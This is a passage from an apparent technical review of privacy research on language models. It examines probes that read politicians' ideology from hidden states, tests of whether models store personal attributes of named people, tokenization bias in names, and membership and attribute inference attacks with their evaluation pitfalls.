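This is only an inference from the overall figures, because Kim and colleagues don't report a correlation within parties and their other checks don't settle the matter. In one, they replaced each score y with sin(10y), which scrambles the order of the scale, and the best correlation fell to about 0.55. But the new scores still carry information about party. A Democrat's score of −0.4 becomes 0.76 and a Republican's score of 0.5 becomes −0.96, so a probe that detects only party could still do fairly well. Shuffling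 scores within each party would be a better control. Probes trained on the shuffled scores could reach a correlation of at most about 0.75, and the gap between their correlation and that of the real probes would show how much the heads encode beyond party.

Better evidence that models pick up differences within parties comes from their answers, not their hidden states. *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions* (2023) had a model compare pairs of senators and used the results to place them all on one scale. The scale agreed closely with DW-NOMINATE overall but differed on senators who vote against their own party because it isn't extreme enough. DW-NOMINATE moves these senators towards the centre, while the model's comparisons put them at the ends of the scale. The model's scale also predicted people's judgements of the senators better. A probe trained on DW-NOMINATE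 could therefore score worse for placing such a senator correctly.

### Was politics really unasked for?

Kim and colleagues asked models to write a statement by a politician, which requires some idea of the politician's views. The result therefore shows that models can retrieve a lawmaker's politics when it is useful, but it is weaker evidence that they represent this information when the task doesn't require it.

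Nourji's (2026) Brown University thesis, *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, comes closer to testing incidental encoding. He first repeated the original experiment on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with best correlations of 0.854, 0.881 and 0.833. He then replaced the prompt with one that asked the model only to output the name with its characters reversed, a task that doesn't require political information. The best heads still reached correlations of 0.771, 0.682 and 0.692.

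This is the clearest evidence so far that a model can encode a named person's politics when neither the prompt nor the task requires it. The correlations are lower than with the political prompt, and party alone could explain nearly all of the remaining correlation. That would still be a privacy concern, because data protection law protects party affiliation as a political opinion.

It is less clear whether the models have stored each lawmaker's party or are inferring it from the name. Women and members of ethnic minorities in Congress are disproportionately Democrats, so a probe that could read only gender or ethnicity from a name would still predict party better than chance. One way to find out would be to train a second probe on the fixed embeddings of the name's tokens, before the model processes them, and see how much worse it does. *Probing Classifiers* lists baselines of this type,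 along with probes on randomised models, which often score surprisingly well. Nourji suggests testing names that don't belong to politicians, and lists analyses that control for party or country as future work.

The master's thesis *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) trained probes on lawmakers' names, as before, but tested them on 550 official portraits of members of the same Congress. The model, Qwen3-VL, processes both images and text, and was prompted only to describe each picture in one sentence. The probe score averaged across each portrait correlated at 0.54 with the member's DW-NOMINATE score. For 1,367 pictures that members had posted on Twitter, the correlation was 0.58 after averaging by member. Zhang accepts that the model may recognise some of the faces. It could also be responding to gender, ethnicity or clothes, in which case the portrait score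 would be a guess from appearance, much like a guess from a name.

### Less familiar politicians

Nourji's thesis mainly aimed to try the method outside the United States. It covered 695 members of the European Parliament that sat from 1999 to 2004, with scores calculated from their votes in much the same way as DW-NOMINATE scores. The prompt was the same apart from the year and the name of the institution.

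| Group | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress, 2019–2021 | 0.854 | 0.881 | 0.833 |
| US Congress, 1999–2001 | 0.828 | 0.874 | 0.813 |
| European Parliament, 1999–2004 | 0.415 | 0.667 | 0.458 |

The European results are clearly better than chance but much weaker than the American ones. The probes also overfitted more. For the best European heads, the correlation fell by between 0.075 and 0.169 from the training group to the test group, compared with 0.023 or less for the recent Congress. The models did nearly as well on the American Congress of the same period as on the recent one, so the age of the data doesn't explain the gap.

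Nourji's leading candidate explanations are that European members appear less often in English-language training text and that left and right in Europe don't line up with the American scale. The number of parties may be another reason. In Congress, one yes-or-no fact about a member's party is enough for a probe to reach 0.75. The European Parliament has many political groups from 15 countries, so the model needs a more specific fact about each person, probably learned from less text.

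The heads that worked best for Congress also tended to work best for the European Parliament, with a correlation of 0.85 to 0.92 between the two rankings. Kim and colleagues had found similarly mixed results when they applied their American probes to 411 political parties around the world, with an overall correlation of 0.531. The correlation was between 0.845 and 0.920 in New Zealand, Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom and negative in some other countries, though a single country has few parties to rank.

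These comparisons are the best available hint of what happens with people who are less well documented than American lawmakers. For Llama 2 and Qwen, the correlation dropped by almost half for members of the European Parliament, and even an obscure member has left far more public text than most private people. Llama 3.1 did markedly better, so the drop depends on the model.

### Does the direction mean ideology?

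If a probe has found the model's general representation of liberal and conservative, the same direction should also affect the model's behavior on other political tasks. Zhang (2025), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, tested this in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B by adding the direction to the outputs of the most predictive attention heads during such tasks.

In one task, the models judged whether each of 240 short policy statements leaned liberal or conservative. Pushing Llama 2 to the left made it label more of them conservative, as if the centre had moved, and pushing it to the right made it label more of them liberal. Qwen mostly followed the same pattern. Llama 3.1 usually did the opposite, labelling more statements liberal when pushed to the left.

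In another task, the models played a liberal or a conservative voter choosing between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. The liberal voter chose Biden almost regardless of the push. The conservative voter's choice changed more, but for Llama 2 a push to the right made Biden more likely. Zhang's explanation is that voting choices depend on something other than the direction the probes found, and that the models' later training may also make some answers hard to change.

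A direction learned from lawmakers' names has some general political meaning, but its effect varies between models and tasks. A probe labelled "ideology" therefore measures only what its training labels measured, so researchers auditing a model would have to validate it on people outside politics before using it on them.

### Which attributes researchers have tested

Politics dominates the evidence. The table lists the main probing results by attribute and shows what each probe had to work with.

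| Attribute | Whose, and from what | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideology (Kim and colleagues) | US lawmakers, from names in a political prompt | Three 7B models | Best rank correlation 0.846–0.861 |
| Ideology (Nourji) | US lawmakers, from names in a spelling task | Three 7B–8B models | Best rank correlation 0.682–0.771 |
| Ideology (Zhang) | US lawmakers, from portraits | Qwen3-VL | Correlation 0.54 |
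| Gender (Van Koevering and Field) | Nobody in particular, from common first names | Llama 3.2 3B | 72% accuracy, chance 50% |
| Gender (Lauscher and colleagues) | Authors of Facebook posts, from the text | RoBERTa large | F1 score 81% for public figures, 57% for members of Congress |

The last row comes from *SocioProbe* (Lauscher, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022), which studied whether models encode the gender and age of a text's author. It tested the RoBERTa and DeBERTa families, which predate today's chatbots, on product reviews and social media posts. The F1 score combines how many of the true cases a classifier finds with how often its positive predictions are right. The members of Congress are an interesting comparison because their names often suggest a gender but their official posts reveal little. Across all the datasets, models trained on more text encoded gender and age better, and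 the improvement showed no sign of levelling off at 30 billion words.

The ethnicity results described so far concern invented job applicants and hospital patients known only from their notes. They show that models encode race when a prompt contains cues to it, but not that a probe can read a real person's ethnicity from a stored association with their name.

None of the studies discussed here trained a probe to read the religion, health or sexual orientation of named people. Other researchers may have done so, and the lack of a result here doesn't show that models don't encode these attributes. A model can learn someone's faith or illness from a biography in the same way it learns a senator's party, but it may have fewer examples to learn from, since a senator's name routinely appears with a party label while a person's illness may appear in only a handful of articles.

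Religion would be the easiest of these to test. Many members of Congress state their religion publicly, so researchers could reuse the same names and the spelling prompt with new labels. They would have to control for party, which is correlated with religion, and have enough people of each faith to train on. Health and sexual orientation are harder to test because reliable labels exist mainly for people who have chosen to disclose this information, and a probe trained on those people might be detecting the publicity that followed the disclosure.

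The models are also small by current standards. The experiments on lawmakers' names used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, except for a replication by Kim and colleagues on Gemma 2 2B. Both they and Nourji caution that larger models may behave differently. Larger models generally recall more facts about obscure people, so they probably encode at least as much about them, but researchers can't check this on the leading commercial models without access to their hidden states.

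## Asking a model about a name: remembered facts and guesses

Anyone can ask a commercial model about a person and check the answer, even without access to the model's hidden states. If the answers are right more often than expected by chance, the model must be using the name, either to recall a stored association or to make a guess.

### Letting people test a model with their own details

An early test of this kind came from Kim, Yun and colleagues, in *ProPILE* (2023). People who want to know whether a model can reveal their phone number put their name and other details, such as their email and postal addresses, into a prompt and ask for the number. In the researchers' definition, the model exposes a link if the other details make the right answer more likely:

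P(phone number | name, email, address) > P(phone number)

They tried this on OPT-1.3B, a small open model. Its training data included the Pile, a public collection of text where the researchers could look up the right answers. There they found phone numbers, email addresses and postal addresses for 10,000 people, and family relationships and universities for others. Even a tiny probability matters for a popular service. If 10,000 users each make ten attempts to extract a phone number that the model produces 0.01% of the time, about ten attempts will succeed.

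The inequality does not distinguish stored facts from guesses. A university email address makes that university a more likely answer even if no training text mentions the person. An exact phone number is much better evidence of a stored association, because the other details reveal little about its digits.

### How WikiMem scores an association

WikiMem, the test set in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, covers many more attributes, including spouse, blood type and criminal convictions. Its creator, Dimitri Staufer, produced one plain sentence for each property and used language models to write and select ten paraphrases. The test has five steps:

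1. Insert the person's name into one of the sentences, such as "X's occupation is Y".
2. Complete the sentence with the true value (biologist) and, separately, with 100 false values from other people's Wikidata entries (nurse, carpenter and so on).
3. Calculate how probable each completed sentence is according to the model.
4. Correct for what the model predicts about people in general and about people with similar names.
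5. Rank the values. If the true value comes first, the association counts as memorised for that wording.

Step 3 uses the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which adds up −log p over the tokens of the sentence, where p is the probability of each token given the ones before it. A lower NLL means a more probable sentence. Step 4 turns the NLLs into a score:

score = [NLL(this person) − NLL(name)] − average of [NLL(this person) − NLL(similar name)]

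All four NLLs are for the same value. The first bracket measures how much more likely the value becomes when the name replaces the words "This person". The second does the same for scrambled versions of the name, such as "Enaj Doe" and "Jane Eod" for "Jane Doe".

Suppose Ana Ferreira is a Danish citizen, and the test uses only four countries. The NLLs in this table are invented and cover only the tokens of the country's name:

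| Value | NLL, Ana Ferreira | NLL, "This person" | NLL, similar names | First bracket | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| Brazil | 3.6 | 5.5 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| Denmark | 4.1 | 6.2 | 7.0 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| Japan | 8.0 | 5.0 | 8.1 | −3.0 | 0.1 |

Portugal is the most likely completion, and it still ranks first after the comparison with "This person". But Portugal is nearly as likely for the similar names, so most of its lead comes from what the name looks like. Denmark is likely only for Ana Ferreira herself, so it ranks first when the comparison is with the similar names.

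The test also measures the strength of a memorised association. Each value has a margin, which is its score minus the highest score among the other values. Denmark's margin is 2.9 − 0.4 = 2.5. Its strength is this margin minus the average margin, divided by the standard deviation of the margins, which gives about 1.7.

Staufer gives the second bracket in the formula a weight of 1, so the NLL for "This person" is added once and subtracted once, and cancels out. The score is then the NLL for similar names minus the NLL for the real name, which for Denmark is 7.0 − 4.1. How useful the score is therefore depends on how good a comparison the similar names are.

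The test can also miss stored facts that are easy to guess. An NLL can't fall below zero, so a value's score can't exceed its NLL for similar names. If "female" has an NLL of 0.1 for names similar to Maria's, it can score at most 0.1, however much the model has learned about Maria.

### Results by fame and model size

Staufer tested 15 open models, with between 410 million and 70 billion parameters, on questions about the occupation, languages, birthplace, gender and citizenship of 200 people on Wikidata. Half of these people were well known and half less so, based on the views, length and number of language editions of their Wikipedia articles.

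All the models did better on the well-known people. In Llama 3.1 8B, the true value came first for 38.8% of wordings for the well-known group and 22.4% for the other. Model size had a less consistent effect, as the results for the lesser-known group show:

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 11.7% (6.9B) | 9.5% (12B) |
| Qwen3 | 11.7% (8B) | 18.3% (30B) |
| Llama 3.1 | 22.4% (8B) | 18.7% (70B) |
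| Mistral | 13.5% (7B) | 6.9% (24B) |

The smallest model, Pythia 410M, scored only 4.4%. Beyond about 7 billion parameters, though, the larger model scored lower in three of the four model families. The associations still kept getting stronger with size, from 2.73 in the smallest model to 3.77 in the largest. Staufer questioned the larger Mistral model by hand, with hints from Wikipedia, and got only general answers. He suspects that its developers filtered or deduplicated its training data.

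The results also depend on how many wordings have to succeed. If one success out of 11 is enough, Llama 3.1 8B passes for more than 80% of the well-known people on every property. Chance can't explain this, because a random ranking of 101 values would put the true one first about 1% of the time for a single wording, and about 10% of the time for at least one of 11 independent wordings. But the lenient count exaggerates what an outsider could learn, because picking out the successful wording requires already knowing the right answer. Someone trying to discover the fact would see several conflicting answers.

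Instruction tuning raised the rates for the other properties but lowered the rate for gender to nearly zero in Llama 3.1 8B. Staufer suggests that the developers added safety constraints for gender. The low ceiling on guessable values could also contribute to the low rates, although it wouldn't by itself explain the fall.

### Extending the test to closed models

Staufer and Morehouse adapted WikiMem for closed models. A typical prompt in their version is "João Ferreira's eye color is bl", and the model has to complete the last word. For most features they used five wordings, each combined with the first two letters of every true value and with 20 random pairs of letters. The model's top answer is mainly the value it produces most often. Its "confidence" is high if its completions are concentrated on one value, even if that value is wrong.

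They tested 50 features on eight models from 2024 and 2025, ranging from Qwen3 4B to GPT-5 and Grok-3. The subjects were famous people from Wikidata, 100 for each feature, and 100 people who don't exist. They invented the nonexistent people's names by combining common first names and surnames from different countries. They then swapped vowels in each name to create near-misses, searched Google for the name and its near-misses, and discarded the name if Google suggested a different spelling for any of them.

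Models were generally more confident about the famous people than about the invented ones. The gap was smallest in Gemini Flash 2.0 and Llama 3.1 8B and largest in Ministral 8B, which had almost no confidence in its answers about invented people, perhaps because its developers had trained it not to make things up.

The gap is evidence that models store facts about famous people, but it probably exaggerates how much of the models' confidence comes from memory. An invented person whose first name and surname come from different countries gives a model conflicting clues, and so less to base a guess on than most real names do. Invented people also have no true values, so their prompts never include the first letters of a right answer.

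For famous people, the test covered several sensitive attributes that the probing studies left out. The table shows precision, the percentage of a model's selected answers that matched Wikidata:

| Attribute | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Grok-3 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual orientation | 88% | 88% | 89% | 76% |
| Political party | 76% | 83% | 70% | 52% |
| Religion | 64% | 65% | 72% | 59% |
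| Medical condition | 29% | 29% | 52% | 20% |

These figures are probably a little high because the prompts included the first letters of the right answers, and the scoring accepted answers that were similar in meaning. A related but incorrect religion or orientation could therefore count as correct. Even so, the models clearly associate many famous people with sensitive attributes, and do worst on health.

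Some confident answers were defaults that a model would give for almost anybody. Many models repeatedly answered "ambidextrous" for handedness and "+1" for a phone number. Other defaults included "male" for gender, "blonde" for hair colour and "bisexual" for sexual orientation. A default is not evidence about the person, but a reader who sees only one answer can't tell that it is a default. The answer "bisexual" is also false for most of the people it is given for.

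### What GPT-4o got right about ordinary people

The 303 EU residents in the study by Staufer and Morehouse used a web version of the test called LMP2. Each participant chose three features, entered the true values and judged whether GPT-4o's top answer was correct. It was correct 45% of the time. Simple guesses would also do well on many of the 11 features that reached 60%:

| Feature | Correct answers | What guessing could achieve |
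|---|---|---|
| Gender | 101 of 107 | About 62% by always answering "male"; far more from first names |
| Number of people killed | 7 of 8 | Nearly 100% by always answering zero |
| Sexual orientation | 51 of 61 | About 90% by always answering "heterosexual", going by typical surveys |
| Native language | 43 of 56 | Names often suggest it |
| Eye colour | 39 of 54 | Some colours are common, and names suggest a region |
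| Hair colour | 31 of 43 | As for eye colour |
| Facial hair | 10 of 14 | Gender helps |
| Awards received | 2 of 3 | Too few cases to judge |
| Languages spoken | 19 of 30 | Nearly 100% by answering "English", which the study required |
| Citizenship | 18 of 29 | Names often suggest it |
| Place of education | 6 of 10 | Hard to guess, but few cases |

How much a score reveals about memory depends on how good the guesses are. If a model has stored the attribute for a share m of people and guesses correctly for a share g of the rest, then

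accuracy = m + (1 − m) × g

Accuracy for eye colour was 72%. If guesses are right half the time, the share of answers that come from memory (m) is 44%, but if guesses are right 65% of the time, m is 20%. For sexual orientation, always giving the most common answer would probably score higher than GPT-4o did, so GPT-4o could have reached its score without remembering any facts.

Staufer and Morehouse reply that a model that always named the most common value would fail on people with less common traits. GPT-4o's accuracy stayed fairly high for such people, including those with blue eyes. The researchers call this analysis exploratory because some groups contained only one person. They also accept that names may have helped the model guess, since a Swedish name, for example, makes blue eyes more likely.

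Another problem with this reply is that some of the prompts contained the first two letters of the user's own answer, and the random pairs didn't always disguise them. Every random pair included a vowel, so "bl", "br" and "gr" never occurred by chance. GPT-4o received "eye color is bl" only if the user had entered a colour such as blue. The researchers did compare each answer with the one for a generic "Person", but this affected only a component with 5% of the weight in the ranking. The other 95% depended on how often the model produced the value, including when the prompt contained a hint.

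The hint didn't always lead GPT-4o to the right answer. About nine in ten people are right-handed, yet the model got the handedness of only 1 user in 17 right, probably because it defaulted to "ambidextrous". This supports the researchers' point that the model wasn't simply naming the most common value for every feature.

Occupation is a better test of memory, because people often post their jobs online and a job is hard to guess from a name. Of the 30 participants who chose occupation, 25 said theirs was online, but GPT-4o was right about only two. It did little better on academic degrees, with 4 right out of 23. The method tends to cut answers down to one word, which makes some jobs hard to match, but a model with many stored facts about these people should still have done better.

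The accuracy for different kinds of names also suggests that models were guessing from the name rather than remembering facts about the person. People with rare names have fewer namesakes for a model to confuse them with, yet accuracy was slightly lower for them than for people with common names (46% against 50%). Accuracy was 50% for people who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background, and 28% for those who thought it didn't.

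However, accuracy was 61% for features that participants had seen or put online and 32% for the rest, which Staufer and Morehouse take as a sign that guessing doesn't fully explain the accuracy. But gender was both the easiest feature to guess and one of the most likely to be online, so the gap partly reflects which features people post.

GPT-4o did poorly on other sensitive attributes. It was right about religion for 14 of 33 people, political ideology for 3 of 16, and medical conditions for none of 9. This is somewhat reassuring for ordinary people, but larger models did much better than smaller ones on the famous group, and newer models may have stored more.

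Most participants (72%) said they would want language models to erase or correct personal data generated about them, but they considered only 4% of the answers they saw a privacy violation. Most had picked fairly harmless features. Fewer than 3% chose medical condition or phone number, which were among the features that most worried the 155 people in an earlier survey by the same researchers.

### What a name gives away

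Models can guess a person's attributes from their name because names correlate with gender, family, language and culture, and training text reflects this. *Understanding Intrinsic Socioeconomic Biases in Large Language Models* (Arzaghi, Carichon and Farnadi, 2024) found that older models such as GPT-2 and Llama 2 could already infer race and gender from names, and associated the names with wealth or poverty.

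When names are compared to study these guesses, they can differ in their number of tokens as well as in what they suggest about a person. "Emily" may be one token and "Emilee" two, depending on the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, checked almost 500,000 first names from Florida's voter register against 12 tokenizers. Only 23,095 names were a single token in at least one tokenizer, and 4,052 were a single token in all 12.

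Tokenizers are more likely to give a name its own token if it is associated with men rather than women, or with white people rather than Black people. Among 7,469 of the more common names, 50% of those associated with men were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 26% of those associated with women. The same was true of 47% of names associated with white people and 18% of those associated with Black people. Frequency and length explain part of these differences. With both held constant, the odds of being a single token were still 3.4 times as high for men's names as for women's, and 0.42 times as high for Black-associated names as for white-associated ones.

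Nayeem and Rafiei then used a method called NAMETRACE to test whether this affects what happens inside a model. They made 200 pairs of names, each with one single-token name and one of two or three tokens. Both names in a pair had the same racial and gender associations and were similar in length and in frequency among voters. They put the names into prompts about a fellowship, a job, a medical assessment and a loan. At a middle layer, they converted the hidden state into probabilities for a set of adjectives and calculated a weighted sum. For the fellowship, "excellent" had a weight of 5.00, "promising" 0.94 and "lacking" −3.13.

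On average across three small open models, single-token names scored higher on all four tasks, by 0.131 for the fellowship and by 0.051 to 0.072 for the others. These gaps are small on a scale from −5 to 5. In the medical task, a higher score meant more concern about the person's health, so that gap wasn't in their favour. The pattern was clear in Qwen3 4B, weaker in Llama 3.1 8B and mixed in Ministral 3B, where the loan gap was negative. The gaps for hiring and medical concern had reversed by the models' final output.

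Subtracting the average gap in one half of the pairs removed between 73% and 97% of the gap in the other half, so the two kinds of name differ systematically. Nayeem and Rafiei don't claim that tokenization causes the difference. Two names that are equally common among Florida voters may appear at very different rates in training text, and a name that appears more often there is more likely to get its own token.

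Scrambling a name, as WikiMem does, usually changes its tokens. If "Jane" is one token and "Enaj" is two or three, a true value may become less likely because the model processes the scrambled name less well, even if it has no stored facts about Jane Doe. The test would then count part of a name-based guess as a stored association.

### Telling a stored association from a guess

One way to tell remembered facts from guesses is to ask the model the same question about invented people. If it gives João Ferreira and a hundred invented Portuguese men the same religion, it could have produced its answer about João without a stored fact about him. The invented names should suggest the same gender and origin as the real name and have about as many tokens. The accuracy of such guesses is one form of what privacy researchers call an imputation baseline.

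A near-miss name should lead the model to make the same guess without retrieving facts about the original person. Misspellings do this imperfectly because they change the tokens, and a model may still recognize the intended name and retrieve those facts. Ferreira and Pereira are both common Portuguese surnames, so replacing João Ferreira with João Pereira is a cleaner change, provided that no well-known João Pereira exists.

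Namesakes allow a test in which the name stays the same. Suppose one João Ferreira is a Catholic violinist and another is a Buddhist chemist. A model guessing from the name alone would give both men the same religion, so if it gets both right when the prompt mentions their jobs, it has probably stored something about each man. The added detail mustn't hint at the answer, as a home city might. It is unclear how well models use such details. Staufer and Morehouse expect more context to bring out more personal data, but in the original WikiMem experiments, adding facts about the person lowered the rates in every model.

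Finally, researchers can ask about traits that a name doesn't predict. Staufer and Morehouse put the chance of guessing a full date of birth at less than one in 35,000. GPT-4o gave famous people's birth dates with 83% precision, although the scoring may have accepted some dates that were only close. It was right 4% of the time for ordinary participants, who checked the answers themselves.

Attributes with only a few possible values, such as party or sexual orientation, are harder to test this way because guesses are often right. The most informative cases are people whose names suggest the wrong answer, like the Danish Ana Ferreira. If a model is right about many such people without a hint in the prompt, but gives the usual guess for invented people with similar names, it has almost certainly learned something about the real people as individuals.

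## Membership inference and attribute inference attacks

Before chatbots were common, privacy researchers were already trying to distinguish memorized data from guesses, mostly in models trained on tables of personal records. They use two kinds of attack. In membership inference, the attacker tries to determine whether a given text or record was in a model's training data. In attribute inference, the attacker knows part of a person's record and uses the model to guess the rest. Researchers define both as games that specify what information and access the attacker has and what counts as success.

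### The membership game

Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, describe a game with four steps:

1. A trainer draws records at random from a population and trains a model on them.
2. The trainer flips a coin. Heads means picking a record from the training set, and tails means drawing a fresh one from the population.
3. The attacker sees the record and has access to the model. They also know the size of the training set and what the population looks like.
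4. The attacker guesses how the coin landed.

The attacker's score is the membership advantage:

membership advantage = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

The attacker's advantage is the true-positive rate, the share of training records it correctly calls members, minus the false-positive rate, the share of fresh records it wrongly calls members. Random guessing scores 0 and a perfect attack scores almost 1. Both kinds of record come from the same population, so the record alone gives no clue about which kind it is, and any advantage must come from the model.

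Membership can be sensitive in itself. If a hospital trains a model only on patients with HIV, anyone who learns that a patient's record was in the training data also learns the diagnosis. If a language model is trained on a large part of the web, learning that a particular news article was in its training data usually reveals much less.

### From the loss test to the likelihood-ratio test

Training lowers a model's loss, the average negative log-likelihood per token, on its training texts. The simplest attack, the loss test, classifies a text as a member of the training set if its loss is below a chosen threshold.

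The loss test works best on models that overfit, meaning their loss is much lower on training data than on new data from the same population. Yeom and colleagues proved that the advantage of one simple attack is directly proportional to this gap. They also showed that overfitting isn't necessary for membership inference, because a dishonest trainer could build a model that hardly overfits but still signals membership through its answers.

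The main weakness of the loss test is that texts differ in how predictable they are. A nursery rhyme has a low loss in almost any model, while a hospital letter full of surnames and drug doses has a high loss even if it was in the training data.

The likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, corrects for this by estimating what the loss of each text would be with and without training on it. The attacker trains many reference models of the same design as the target, each on a random half of a large pool of texts. Any given text is then in the training data of about half the reference models. The attacker compares the text's loss in the target with its losses in the two groups:

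likelihood ratio = P(this loss, if the text was in the training data) / P(this loss, if it wasn't)

The numbers in this example are invented. The spread is the standard deviation of the loss across reference models.

| Text | Average loss, in training data | Average loss, not in training data | Spread | Loss in the target | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursery rhyme | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.1 |
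| Hospital letter | 3.00 | 3.40 | 0.10 | 3.05 | About 400 |

By the loss test, the nursery rhyme would be the likelier member. But its loss would be about the same whether or not it was in the training data, so it is hardly any evidence of membership. The letter's loss is half a standard deviation from the average for models trained on the letter and 3.5 from the average for models trained without it. If the losses follow bell curves, the ratio is e^(−0.5²/2) / e^(−3.5²/2) = e^6, or about 400, which is strong evidence that the letter was in the training data. WikiMem's comparison with similar names is the same kind of correction but takes less compute, since it changes the name instead of retraining the model.

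### Why average accuracy is misleading

Suppose an attacker has a list of 100,000 people, and the records of 1,000 of them were in a hospital model's training data. The attacker can choose between two attacks:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | 60% | 10% |
| False-positive rate | 40% | 0.1% |
| Accuracy with equal numbers of members and non-members | 60% | 55% |
| Members it flags | 600 | 100 |
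| Non-members it flags | 39,600 | 99 |
| Chance that a flagged person is a member | 1.5% | 50% |

Attack A is more accurate on average but reveals almost nothing about any particular person. Attack B misses most members, but half of the people it flags were in the training data, compared with 1% of the whole list. This is a serious breach for those 100 patients. Researchers therefore often report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, such as 1%.

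The other common measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5. Like accuracy, the AUC is an average, so it can be low even when a few people are easy to identify.

### Strong attacks on language models

LiRA takes a lot of compute, because the attacker may have to train a hundred or more models to attack one. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran the first large test of LiRA on language models. They trained more than 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters on web text. They used 128 reference models for each attack, and adding more made almost no difference.

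In one study, membership inference attacks had an AUC between 0.547 and 0.699 against models trained once on the amount of text usually recommended for their size. Larger models weren't consistently easier to attack, and repeating the training data mattered more than model size. For a model with 140 million parameters, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. Longer texts and texts that came late in training also tended to be more vulnerable.

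Even among the 1,000 texts with the highest scores, 287 were not members, in a pool where about half the texts were members. The final version of *Exploring the Limits of Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* adds that many decisions about single texts are so unstable that they are statistically no different from a coin flip. Retraining the same model with the data in another order can reverse them.

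Identifying a member also didn't mean an attacker could extract its text. Hayes and colleagues gave the model the first 50 tokens of each of the 713 members and calculated how likely it was to produce the next 50. Even for the easiest text, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of success.

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests two reasons why these attacks perform poorly. A model that sees each text once among a huge number of others may retain little trace of it. The distinction between members and non-members is also unclear, because a text outside the training data may share long passages with texts inside it.

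### When the date gives the answer away

Several earlier papers had reported AUCs of about 0.8 for attacks that needed much less compute. Most had not followed Yeom and colleagues' definition of the membership inference game. Companies rarely publish their training data, so researchers had guessed which texts were members. They often used old texts from a source the model had probably trained on as members, and texts from after its training cutoff as non-members.

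Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) showed in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* that simple methods can tell members from non-members better than published attacks, without using the language model. In WikiMIA, one of their datasets, the members are Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and the non-members are pages from 2023 or later. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the best published attack found 43.2% of the members, looking for dates in the text found 52.3%, and a classifier that counted words found 94.7%.

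These blind attacks beat the best published results on all eight datasets tested. On BookMIA, which compares excerpts from older and newer books, counting words gave an AUC of 91.4%, against 88.0% for the best attack on GPT-3. Word use differed even between scientific papers from consecutive months. Papers from March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or "iccvfinalcopy", a term linked to a conference whose submission deadline fell in March.

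In *SoK*, a review of the field, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) found similar problems in six datasets. The published attacks may still detect something about membership, but their scores can't show that they do, because an attack could reach the same score by detecting when a text was written.

*OLMo-Detect* is the most careful comparison so far. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (October 2026) used OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data is public. They matched members and non-members on wording, and on date and quality where they could, and removed non-members that shared too much text with the training data. A classifier given only the texts then did no better than chance at telling members from non-members.

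The best of 18 attacks reached an average AUC of 0.68. One of the best and simplest adjusts the loss test for how easily a text can be compressed. Attacks that learn from labelled examples did no better overall, and did worse when the examples came from other kinds of text. When Shi and colleagues stopped matching the two groups, individual AUCs changed by up to 0.42, with some rising and others falling.

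Membership can be easy to detect for particular kinds of text even when the overall average is low. On a set of school maths problems, five of the better attacks averaged 0.97 on the 32-billion-parameter model. It is hard to say how easy biographies are to detect, because Shi and colleagues had no matching non-members for Wikipedia and had to leave it out.

### Does memTrace detect training data?

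Most of these attacks use only a model's token probabilities. In *Neural Breadcrumbs*, Makhija, Arivazhagan and colleagues (2026) argue that the evidence of membership is inside the model. Their attack, memTrace, calculates statistics from the hidden states and attention weights at every layer, such as how much a hidden state changes from one layer to the next, how confident the model's predictions are, and how narrowly each attention head focuses. For a model with 1 billion parameters, this gives 2,085 numbers per text. A classifier trained on labelled members and non-members then learns which patterns go with membership.

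The average AUC was 0.85, far above the results of LiRA or *OLMo-Detect*. Part of this comes from WikiMIA and BookMIA, where a classifier can succeed without a model. The more interesting results come from MIMIR, a benchmark with members and non-members from the training and test portions of the Pile and no deliberate gap in dates between them. The loss test does little better than chance on most of MIMIR.

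However, one of the models Makhija and colleagues tested, LLaMA, makes these results hard to interpret. The benchmark's labels are right for Pythia because its developers trained it on the Pile. Meta trained LLaMA on its own collection of public text, which shares sources such as Wikipedia with the Pile, and had no reason to leave out the texts in the Pile's test portion. The labels should therefore mean very little for LLaMA, and a real membership attack on it should score close to 0.5.

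| Texts | Loss test, Pythia 6.9B | memTrace, Pythia 6.9B | memTrace, LLaMA 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.52 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| PubMed Central | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Hacker News | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| GitHub | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

memTrace did about as well on LLaMA as on Pythia. The likeliest explanation is that the classifier picks up some difference between the two sets of texts, which any model's hidden states would reflect. Meeus and colleagues had already warned that MIMIR might contain such a difference, because its creators removed non-members that overlapped heavily with the training data. The difference can't be easy to find, since another attack that learns from labelled examples, MIA-Tuner, stayed near 0.5 on the same Wikipedia texts. But Makhija and colleagues don't report how well a classifier would do from the text alone, and without that control the 0.85 is weak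 evidence that hidden states reveal membership.

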